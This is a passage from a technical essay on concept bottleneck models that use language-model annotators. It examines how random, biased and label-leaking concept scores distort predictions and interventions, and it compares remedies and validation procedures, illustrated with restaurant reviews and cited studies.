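| Errors that follow the rating | 1.28 | −0.17 | 91% |

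The leaky scores nearly double the explained variation and inflate the weight of food. They also give service a negative weight, which wrongly suggests that diners dislike good service. The weight is negative because a point of food score is worth two stars when it comes from mood but only one when it comes from food. Good service makes it more likely that the point came from food, so the head subtracts a little.

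The leaky annotator would also look better than the noisy one in a comparison with human food scores, because its scores correlate more closely with the true ones (0.89 against 0.71).

*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found a similar reversal in a simulated drug study with a true effect of 1.0, where the kind of error again mattered more than the number of errors. The least accurate annotator made random errors, which reduced the estimate to about 0.62. Two annotators with higher accuracy made systematic errors, which biased the estimate upward by a larger amount. These annotators labelled the outcome rather than a predictor, so the closest parallel in a bottleneck is a language model that supplies the star ratings.

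### Flipping the labels on purpose

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how much wrong concept labels harm a model. They flipped each concept label at random, with a probability of 10% to 40%, in Koh and colleagues' bird photographs and in a set of animal photographs with 50 categories and 85 attributes. They then trained the scorer and a linear head separately on the corrupted labels and tested the model on new pictures.

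| Labels flipped | Bird concepts right | Species right | Species right after correcting every concept | Animal categories right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% | 86.5% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% | 85.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% | 82.3% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% | 77.1% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% | 41.9% |

The bird model loses 16.6 points of accuracy at the lowest noise level, though its concept accuracy falls by less than 3 points. Small error rates add up over a long list of concepts. With 112 attributes, 85.4% accuracy means about 16 wrong scores per picture. Also flipping the species labels does little further harm.

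Park and colleagues measured interpretability with the concept alignment score, which rates how well the model's internal representations match the true concepts. On the bird dataset, the score fell from 84.3% to 71.8% at 20% noise and to 58.4% at 40%.

The column on corrected concepts shows the effect of the head alone, because every concept score there is right. With 40% of the labels flipped, the corrected model still does worse than the clean model does without correction, because its head learned the wrong weights. At 20% noise, the five most influential concepts for one sparrow species kept roughly their order. At 40%, informative concepts such as "grey back" had almost no weight and irrelevant ones had large weights, which looks like a larger-scale version of the shrinkage and transfer in the food example.

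The damage was concentrated in what Park and colleagues call the susceptible set, the concepts whose accuracy fell by more than the average. Some concepts will always meet that definition, but here the gap was large. About 23% of the bird concepts were in the set, and at 40% noise the model was right on them 39.6% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the others. They also influenced the head's predictions most. For 189 of the 200 species, the five most influential concepts were all susceptible. Correcting a single highly susceptible concept raised species accuracy by around 10 points at 20% or 30% noise, and fewer than five corrections often restored the accuracy of the clean model.

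Park and colleagues suggest that the rarity of concepts may be one reason for these losses. If a concept is present in 5% of pictures and 20% of the labels flip, 23% of the pictures are labelled as having it, and only about one in six of those labels is right. Many concepts in a text bottleneck are also rare. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) repeated the flipping experiment and also found large losses with ordinary training, except on the animal pictures.

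Whether wrong scores noticeably reduce a model's accuracy depends on how it is trained. When Park and colleagues trained the scorer and head jointly on the animal dataset with 40% of the labels flipped, the model still got 81.7% of the categories right, compared with 88.8% with clean labels. Its concept accuracy fell from 77.8% to 57.4%, not far above chance. Debole and colleagues' image models also predicted well from poor concepts.

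### ChatGPT's labels for birds

A language model's errors are unlikely to resemble independent random errors, so Park and colleagues also tested real ones. They asked ChatGPT which of the 112 attributes each bird species has and trained a bottleneck model on the answers, which agreed with the human labels only 21.8% of the time. Species accuracy was 68.5%, compared with 74.3% with the human labels.

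The first figure is hard to interpret. If it covered all the yes/no answers, ChatGPT would have done much worse than guessing, so it probably counts matches in some stricter way, for example only among attributes marked as present. It is still odd that such poor labels caused a drop of 5.8 points when flipping a tenth of the labels at random caused a drop of 16.6.

Accuracy probably fell only slightly because ChatGPT labelled species rather than individual pictures. If it wrongly gives every Heermann's gull a white back, the scorer can learn to answer "white back" whenever it sees that bird, and the head can learn that this answer points to the gull. The 112 answers then work as a code for the species, and a consistent wrong code is nearly as useful as a right one. Random flips spoil the code because they differ from picture to picture. If this is right, the small loss in accuracy is weak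 evidence that the explanations are true, and a user told that the bird is a gull because of its white back would be misinformed.

A text bottleneck scores each review separately, so it has no such code. Its consistent errors must come from the review itself, and the most obvious source is the reviewer's mood.

### When the right value makes things worse

A head trained on wrong scores may predict poorly from correct ones. Suppose GPT-4 tends to give ambiance a +1 whenever the reviewer sounds content. The head learns a large weight for ambiance, because a +1 usually means a happy customer. If a user then reads an unhappy review that praises the room and correctly changes its ambiance score from 0 to +1, the head raises the predicted star rating as if the customer were happy.

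The food example shows how much wrong scores can increase prediction error. Each number is the mean squared error of the predicted rating, in stars squared. No head can get an error below 1.00 from the true food and service values.

| Head | Error with the annotator's food scores | Error after a user enters the true food values |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to true scores, used with noisy ones | 2.00 | 1.00 |
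| Fitted to noisy scores | 1.39 | 1.24 |
| Fitted to scores that follow the rating | 0.18 | 1.05 |

The first head treats every food score as correct, so it predicts badly from noisy scores and perfectly from corrected ones. The second has learned to give food scores less weight, and it gives the user's correct values just as little weight. In the third row, correcting the scores removes the leaked mood information that made the predictions good, and the error becomes almost six times as large.

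Koh and colleagues found the contrast between the first two rows in their knee x-ray experiments. The head trained on true findings had a slightly larger error than the head trained on the model's own scores (0.435 against 0.418), but a smaller error after all ten findings were corrected. They also found that corrections helped a linear head less than a small neural network, and couldn't explain why. That is bad news for text bottlenecks, which mostly use linear heads. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) confirmed that corrections generally work best when the head has learned from true labels. On a set of skin photographs, corrections made the other heads' predictions worse, whichever concepts were corrected first.

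When a model is trained on automatic labels, correcting its concepts can make it much less accurate. Skirzyński and colleagues gave their robot pictures labels for the same twelve concepts twice, once with true labels and once with labels from CLIP. Correcting every uncertain concept raised accuracy from 77.6% to 85.7% for the model trained on true labels and lowered it from 71.9% to 53.6% for the one trained on CLIP labels. The two models also differed in design, so the labels may not account for the whole gap. On photographs of 25 bird species, correcting all 312 attributes lowered a CLIP-labelled model's accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5% and raised that of a model trained on human labels from 39.6% to 70.6%. That was a single run, and up to ten corrections changed little. On skin lesions, correcting two of the seven concepts lowered the CLIP-labelled model's accuracy from 69.7% to 60.0%.

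Much of this loss comes from the leakage in CLIP's soft scores, so hard answers from a language model may suffer less.

Language models can also correct the scores, and the distribution of errors matters there too. In the robot study, a simulated expert and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were each right about 80% of the time, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections and Gemini's only 11%. The expert's errors were spread evenly across concepts, while Gemini's were concentrated on whether the robot has knees, where it did no better than chance. The bottleneck's own detector also failed on knees, so that concept needed correcting most often. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers about knees, the gains swapped too.

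Skirzyński and colleagues also set the head's weight on knees to zero. Accuracy without corrections rose, because the head no longer used a score that was pure noise. But correcting every concept then raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 before. A head fitted to noisy scores would move towards the same result without this intervention, since shrinkage reduces the weights most for the concepts with the noisiest scores, which are the ones a user has most reason to correct.

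## Which remedies work, and against which errors?

Averaging ten answers per review will help if random errors in the food score make a head underrate food. It won't help if the head overrates food because the food score follows the reviewer's mood, since all ten answers follow the mood too. The right remedy therefore depends on whether the errors are random, biased, or informative about the task label.

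### Random error: asking again

In the example above, random errors with a variance of 1 in the food score cut the weight on food from 1 to 0.39 and gave service a false weight of 0.37. If errors are independent from run to run, averaging *k* runs divides their variance by *k*. The table compares this case with one where half of the error variance comes from a misreading that every run repeats.

| Runs averaged | Food / service, independent errors | Food / service, half the error shared |
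|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 / 0.37 | 0.39 / 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.76 / 0.14 | 0.52 / 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.93 / 0.04 | 0.55 / 0.27 |

In the last column, the first five runs give almost all of the benefit, and adding more would never raise the weight on food above 0.56.

For this kind of averaging, Camuffo and colleagues recommend putting three to five paraphrases of each question to two unrelated models and collecting 20 answers to each paraphrase from each model, which makes 120 to 200 calls per judgement. One run of the Text Bottleneck Model needs up to 7,500 judgements, and that many would take at least 900,000 calls under the full protocol. The protocol's minimal version uses 30 calls per judgement. Where the model's answer probabilities are available, a single call can replace the 20 repeats, and a vote among several wordings removes most of the dependence on phrasing.

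If the models disagree a lot (kappa below 0.6), Camuffo and colleagues recommend the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each model's reliability from its agreement with the others and weights its answers accordingly. They warn that language models may make correlated errors. In that case, the method could favour models that share a mistake, because they agree with each other.

### Random error: training that tolerates it

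When a bottleneck uses a smaller scorer trained on a language model's labels, the designer can also change the training so that wrong labels do less harm.

Park and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation. Ordinary training moves the scorer's parameters in the direction that lowers its error. Sharpness-aware training first takes a small step in the direction that raises the error most, works out the correction at that point, and applies it to the original parameters. This produces a scorer whose error stays low when its parameters change slightly, and such scorers tend to fit wrong labels less closely. The table shows the percentage of species or animal categories identified correctly when concept labels were flipped at random.

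| Labels flipped | Birds, ordinary | Birds, sharpness-aware | Animals, ordinary | Animals, sharpness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3 | 79.0 | 86.5 | 87.8 |
| 20% | 50.4 | 54.2 | 82.3 | 85.7 |
| 40% | 4.0 | 5.0 | 41.9 | 46.5 |

On the birds, the gain was largest with clean labels, which suggests that the method improves training in general more than it protects against noise. At 20% noise, it recovered about 4 of the 24 points lost. On the animals, the gain grew with the noise, which looks more like real protection, but at 40% noise the model was still about 40 points below the one trained on clean labels.

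Replacing concept scores with their true values helped much more when Park and colleagues started with the scores the scorer was least sure of in each picture. With 20% of the labels flipped, ten corrections per picture in this order raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 82.0%, while ten in random order raised it only to 62.1%. With 40% flipped, accuracy reached only 10.7% even with the targeted corrections, because the head had learned the wrong weights.

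This strategy depends on the scorer having low confidence when it is wrong. A language model that always counts shouting as part of ambiance does so with high confidence, so its mistakes would be near the bottom of the list.

*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza and colleagues) changes the training objective instead. Ordinary training treats each label as correct, whereas the new objective, concept preference optimisation, assumes only that the label is better than an answer drawn from the scorer's current probabilities. If the drawn answer matches the label, that example does not update the scorer.

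On average, this multiplies the ordinary update by the probability that the scorer would have given a different answer from the label. Suppose the scorer gives "good food" a probability of 0.8. If the label is "good", the update shrinks to 0.2 of its usual size, and if the label is wrongly "bad", it shrinks only to 0.8. The method therefore shrinks updates from wrong labels less than those from right ones when the scorer already favors the correct answer. Penaloza and colleagues prove that noise changes their updates less than it changes ordinary ones, but this is at least partly because all their updates are smaller.

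The measured results are better than this arithmetic might suggest. In one test on the birds, the researchers flipped 10% of the labels that human annotators were most confident about, rising to 40% of those they were least confident about. Species accuracy was 79.3% with the new objective and 73.3% with the ordinary one. With clean labels the figures were 80.0% and 75.3%, so most of the advantage again had little to do with noise. The method also assumes that the task labels are correct.

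Both studies used images, and the label errors they tested were mostly random flips. If GPT-4 marks ambiance as good whenever a reviewer sounds happy, its labels follow a pattern that a scorer can learn from the text, and neither training method discourages the scorer from learning it. Neither method applies when GPT-4 scores every text directly, because the designer doesn't train GPT-4.

### Biased scores: a human-labelled sample

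A modest number of human labels can correct estimates that rest on a much larger number of machine scores. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, prove that the resulting confidence intervals are valid whatever errors the machine makes. For an average, *PERRY* (2025), a paper on evaluating decision policies, gives the formula as

estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*x*ⱼ) + (1/*n*) Σ (*y*ᵢ − *f*(*x*ᵢ))

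The first part is the average machine score *f*(*x*) on *N* texts without human labels. The second part is the average gap between the human label *y* and the machine score on *n* texts that have both.

Suppose an annotator checks 10,400 reviews for complaints about noise, and people also label 400 of them, chosen at random. In those 400, the people find 40 complaints and the annotator reports 56, of which 32 are correct. The annotator misses 8 and wrongly reports 24, so the average gap between the human labels and its own is (8 − 24) / 400, or −4 percentage points. It reports complaints in 15% of the other 10,000 reviews, so the corrected estimate is 15 − 4 = 11%.

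| Method | Estimated share of complaints | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator's scores alone | 15% | 14.3% to 15.7% |
| The 400 human labels alone | 10% | 7.1% to 12.9% |
| Corrected estimate | 11% | 8.2% to 13.8% |
| Corrected estimate, machine scores at half weight | 10.5% | 8.2% to 12.8% |

The interval from the annotator's scores alone is narrow and almost certainly misses the true value. The plain correction is barely more precise than the 400 human labels alone, and would be less precise with a worse annotator. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the machine scores by a factor λ chosen from the data. With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and with λ = 1 it is the plain correction. In this example the best value is about 0.5.

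Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a related method for regressions in which the machine labels are the outcome. They simulated a case where the labels were 90% accurate, and the usual 95% intervals contained the true coefficient only 40% of the time. Their method replaces each label with

corrected label = *g* + (*R* / π)(*y* − *g*)

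where *g* is a prediction of the human label based on the machine's score and other known facts about the text, *R* is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the chance that the text had of being chosen for human labelling. In the noise example π is 1/26. If *g* is simply the annotator's score, an invented complaint that a person checked gets the value 1 + 26 × (0 − 1) = −25. This makes no sense as a label, but it stands in for the invented complaints among the reviews that nobody checked, and the regression comes out right on average.

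The method works with any way of choosing texts that gives every text a known chance of selection above zero. When a concept is rare, a random sample contains few cases of it, so a researcher can instead have people label a larger share of the reviews that the annotator flagged.

In a bottleneck, the machine scores are the inputs to the regression. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (2025) handles this case with a method called Predict-Then-Debias. In its simplest form, the researcher fits the regression three times. Suppose the machine scores for all the reviews give weights of 0.39 for food and 0.37 for service. On the human-labelled sample, the machine scores give 0.42 and 0.35, and the human scores give 1.05 and −0.04. The corrected weight for food is 0.39 + (1.05 − 0.42) = 1.02, and for service it is 0.37 + (−0.04 − 0.35) = −0.02, both close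 to the true values of 1 and 0.

These corrected weights describe what matters to diners, but using them in the bottleneck would be a mistake because the head still receives the annotator's noisy scores. In the example above, a head fitted to true scores had a larger error on noisy ones (2.00 against 1.39). A designer who wants both good predictions and an accurate account of what matters to diners has to report two sets of weights. The correction also leaves individual scores unchanged, so it does not help a user looking at one review's wrong ambiance score.

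The human sample also has to be separate from any texts used to develop the annotator. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that intervals become too narrow if the same data are used for both. This would happen if a designer tried ten prompts on the 400 labelled reviews, kept the one that agreed best with people, and then used the same reviews for the correction.

Another option is to train a scorer on the human labels. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (2023) compares the two approaches on the refugee interviews mentioned earlier, where ChatGPT's codes reversed the sign of the relationship between refugee status and low educational ambition. Smaller models trained on the experts' codes produced coefficients that did not differ from the experts' own, with much smaller standard errors. Since people have to label some texts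 anyway to check a language model for bias, the study suggests that training on those labels may be more reliable. For a text bottleneck, however, every new concept would need its own human labels.

All of these methods treat the human labels as the truth, so they preserve any halo effect in those labels.

### Hidden label information: hiding the task

A correction based on human labels can repair weights that leakage has distorted, because it requires no assumption about the kind of error. The leaked information remains in the scores, however, so designers also try to prevent leakage.

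The simplest precaution is to remove the label, and everything else that isn't part of the concept, from the annotator's prompt. The image annotator that was told each celebrity's gender shows what can happen otherwise. When Camuffo and colleagues added the sentence "Elon Musk backs this model" to their question about two business plans, the result differed by about 13 percentage points from a version that named an unknown person. A famous restaurant's name might affect its food scores in the same way, and deleting names from the reviews takes almost no effort.

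It is less clear whether hiding the purpose of the scores helps. Feng and colleagues hid the task at an earlier step, asking a language model to propose concepts that predict "Y" without telling it that Y was a bird species. The resulting models identified 68.0% of the birds, about as many as models with human concepts and annotations (65.8%), so hiding the task doesn't have to ruin the concept list. But the experiment doesn't show how hiding the task affects the scores, and changing the prompt can't hide cues in the text being scored, such as a reviewer's happy mood.

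A designer can test this by scoring the same few hundred reviews with and without a sentence in the prompt that explains the task. The designer can then compare how well the two sets of scores predict the star rating among reviews that people gave the same concept label.

### Hidden label information: dropping concepts that restate the task

Dropping a concept such as "Overall Restaurant Quality" makes the explanation more useful but probably lowers accuracy, judging by the five runs of the Text Bottleneck Model described earlier. The search has to include a check for such concepts, because a system that adds whatever improves its predictions will otherwise propose a close substitute, such as "Customer Recommendation", in the next round.

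Researchers can test a borderline concept by asking people to guess its score from the star rating alone. If the guesses are nearly always right, the concept adds little information beyond the rating. Removing such concepts does not correct a halo effect on the specific ones that remain.

### Hidden label information: hard scores

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the clearest evidence for hard scores. They generated sets of points on a plane in which the concept was easy to learn but unrelated to the label. A simple classifier still predicted the label with 85.6% accuracy from soft scores, but accuracy fell to 49.5%, which is chance, when they converted the same scores to yes/no answers. They also tested classifying handwritten digits as odd or even, with only "3" and "4" as concepts. After they removed all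 the 3s and 4s, accuracy was 67.3% with soft scores and 50.5% with hard ones. They conclude that hard scores prevent leakage completely.

That conclusion holds for leakage through fine differences between scores. In their experiments the concepts were easy to learn or absent from the pictures, so the yes/no answers contained few errors that could follow the label. Rounding can't remove label information when the yes/no answers themselves follow the label, as in the earlier example of reviews that mention a wait.

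Few measurements of this exist in real systems. Debole and colleagues found a LEAK value of 0.99 for the celebrity faces with a model whose only concept labels were yes/no answers, so it looks like a case of hard labels that leak. But they describe the model's head both as fitted to the yes/no answers and as reading raw, unbounded scores. If the head read raw scores, some of the leakage may have come from them.

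Hard scores also discard information about the concept. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping a language model's full answer probabilities, instead of only its top answer, makes regressions corrected with a human-labelled sample more precise. A designer can still give the head hard scores and store the probabilities for the correction.

As a compromise, Lockhart and colleagues ran the scorer repeatedly with random parts switched off and averaged its yes/no answers, which resembles asking a language model several times. On the points where the concept had no relationship with the label, accuracy stayed at chance (49.7%). On another set, where the concept was impossible to determine for one of the two labels, accuracy rose from 51.9% to 95.2%, because a split vote pointed to that label. Lockhart and colleagues count this as legitimate use of uncertainty, but under a strict definition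 it is task leakage, because the split vote carries information about the label that the concept doesn't account for. A reader who sees an ambiance score of 0.5 wouldn't guess that the head uses the uncertainty itself to predict the label.

### What Bayesian concept search corrects

Feng and colleagues' method, BC-LLM, lets a language model propose concepts and uses data to overrule its bad suggestions. It starts with a short list, usually of four to ten concepts, and repeats four steps:

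1. Remove one concept from the list.
2. Show the language model a summary of a random half of the data and ask for replacements.
3. Have the language model score the texts on the proposed concepts.
4. Compare how well the old and new lists predict the labels in the other half, and accept or reject the replacement.

The search always accepts a replacement that predicts the labels in the second half better. Half the time, it also accepts one that makes those labels half as probable, which keeps it from getting stuck on the first decent list. The method outputs a collection of lists, and the share of lists that contain a concept is its estimated probability that the concept belongs.

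Feng and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, the search settles on the best lists even if the language model's ideas about which concepts matter are poor or contradictory. They define the best list as the one for which the language model's own scores allow the most accurate predictions. The guarantee therefore covers bad suggestions but not wrong scores. If GPT-4 scored food by the reviewer's mood, "food quality" would predict the rating perfectly, and more data would make the search more certain to keep it.

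The experiments also test the choice of concepts more than the scores. In one, the researchers simulated a label from five facts in hospital patients' notes, such as whether the patient smoked or was retired. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted as well as a model given the five true concepts. In another, BC-LLM added four concepts from clinical notes to a hospital's model for predicting readmission, which raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.64. Four clinicians rated the relevance of its concept names at 2.5 out of 3 on average, against at most 2.1 for other methods. A concept with a relevant name can still have inaccurate scores.

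BC-LLM offers some indirect protection. The held-out half guards against concepts that fit only a few training texts, and small leaks can add up less across five concepts than across a hundred.

### Checking one bottleneck

Only a check of the finished model can show whether the chosen remedies worked. The main cost is human labelling, so the first decision is how many texts to label. The table shows the 95% interval around kappa for two concepts. The first is praise for the food, which occurs in half the reviews, with 85% agreement between the annotator and a person. The second is the earlier example of noise complaints, which occur in 5% of reviews, with 95% agreement.

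| Concept | Kappa | Interval with 100 texts | Interval with 400 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.70 | 0.56 to 0.84 | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| Noise complaint | 0.47 | 0.08 to 0.87 | 0.28 to 0.67 |

With 100 texts, the noise result is compatible with anything from almost no agreement to excellent agreement, and even these limits are rough because they depend on about five complaints. Using four times as many texts halves the width of the interval. For common concepts 400 texts are enough, but for rare ones the designer should add flagged texts, as described above, and weight the results to account for each text's chance of selection.

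A reasonable procedure for a restaurant bottleneck would be:

1. **Freeze the model.** Fix the concept records, the answer format, the head and a dated version of the language model. Camuffo and colleagues also recommend recording the provider and the numerical precision.
2. **Set texts aside.** Draw 400 random reviews of the kind the model will score in use, and don't touch them while developing prompts. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) recommends settling the human reference labels first and only then choosing the language model and prompt, and a separate set of about 100 labelled reviews can serve for that choice.
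3. **Label twice, blind.** Two people score every review on the five concepts with the largest weights, using the same written definitions as the annotator. They see neither the star rating, nor the annotator's scores, nor each other's. This takes 4,000 judgements, and a third person settles the disagreements.
4. **Compare each concept separately.** Report kappa between the two people, kappa between the annotator and the settled label, and the difference in average score. Then count the annotator's errors separately for reviews with high and low ratings. The annotator that wrongly reported a wait in 12% of unhappy reviews would make about 24 errors in the unhappy half and none in the happy half.
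5. **Reword the questions.** Score the 400 reviews with two paraphrases of each question, and once more with the original wording to see how much changes by chance.
6. **Edit the texts.** Take 100 reviews and change one concept, then only the verdict, then only neutral words. Someone other than the annotator should write and check the edits.
7. **Add irrelevant concepts.** Run the parking check described earlier on the reviews that don't mention parking, and see whether the errors vary with the star rating.

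The fourth step needs 400 texts to reveal patterns in rare errors. The annotator described earlier, which agreed with people on 97% of reviews, would make about 12 errors in 400 texts, all among the 80 or so reviews in which the food and the rating conflict. In 100 texts it would make about three errors, too few to distinguish the pattern from chance.

If a concept fails, the designer can rewrite its record, score the training texts again and refit the head. The second check needs new reviews, because the old ones influenced the new wording. With many concepts, a few will get poor results by chance, so a single poor result on one step is a reason to investigate further before dropping the concept.

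The check has to be repeated when the language model changes. *Benchmark Illusion* points out that different models generally have different error profiles, so neither the agreement figures nor a correction carries over to a new model. The human labels can be reused, so comparing a new version with people on all five concepts takes 2,000 scores from the language model and no further human work.
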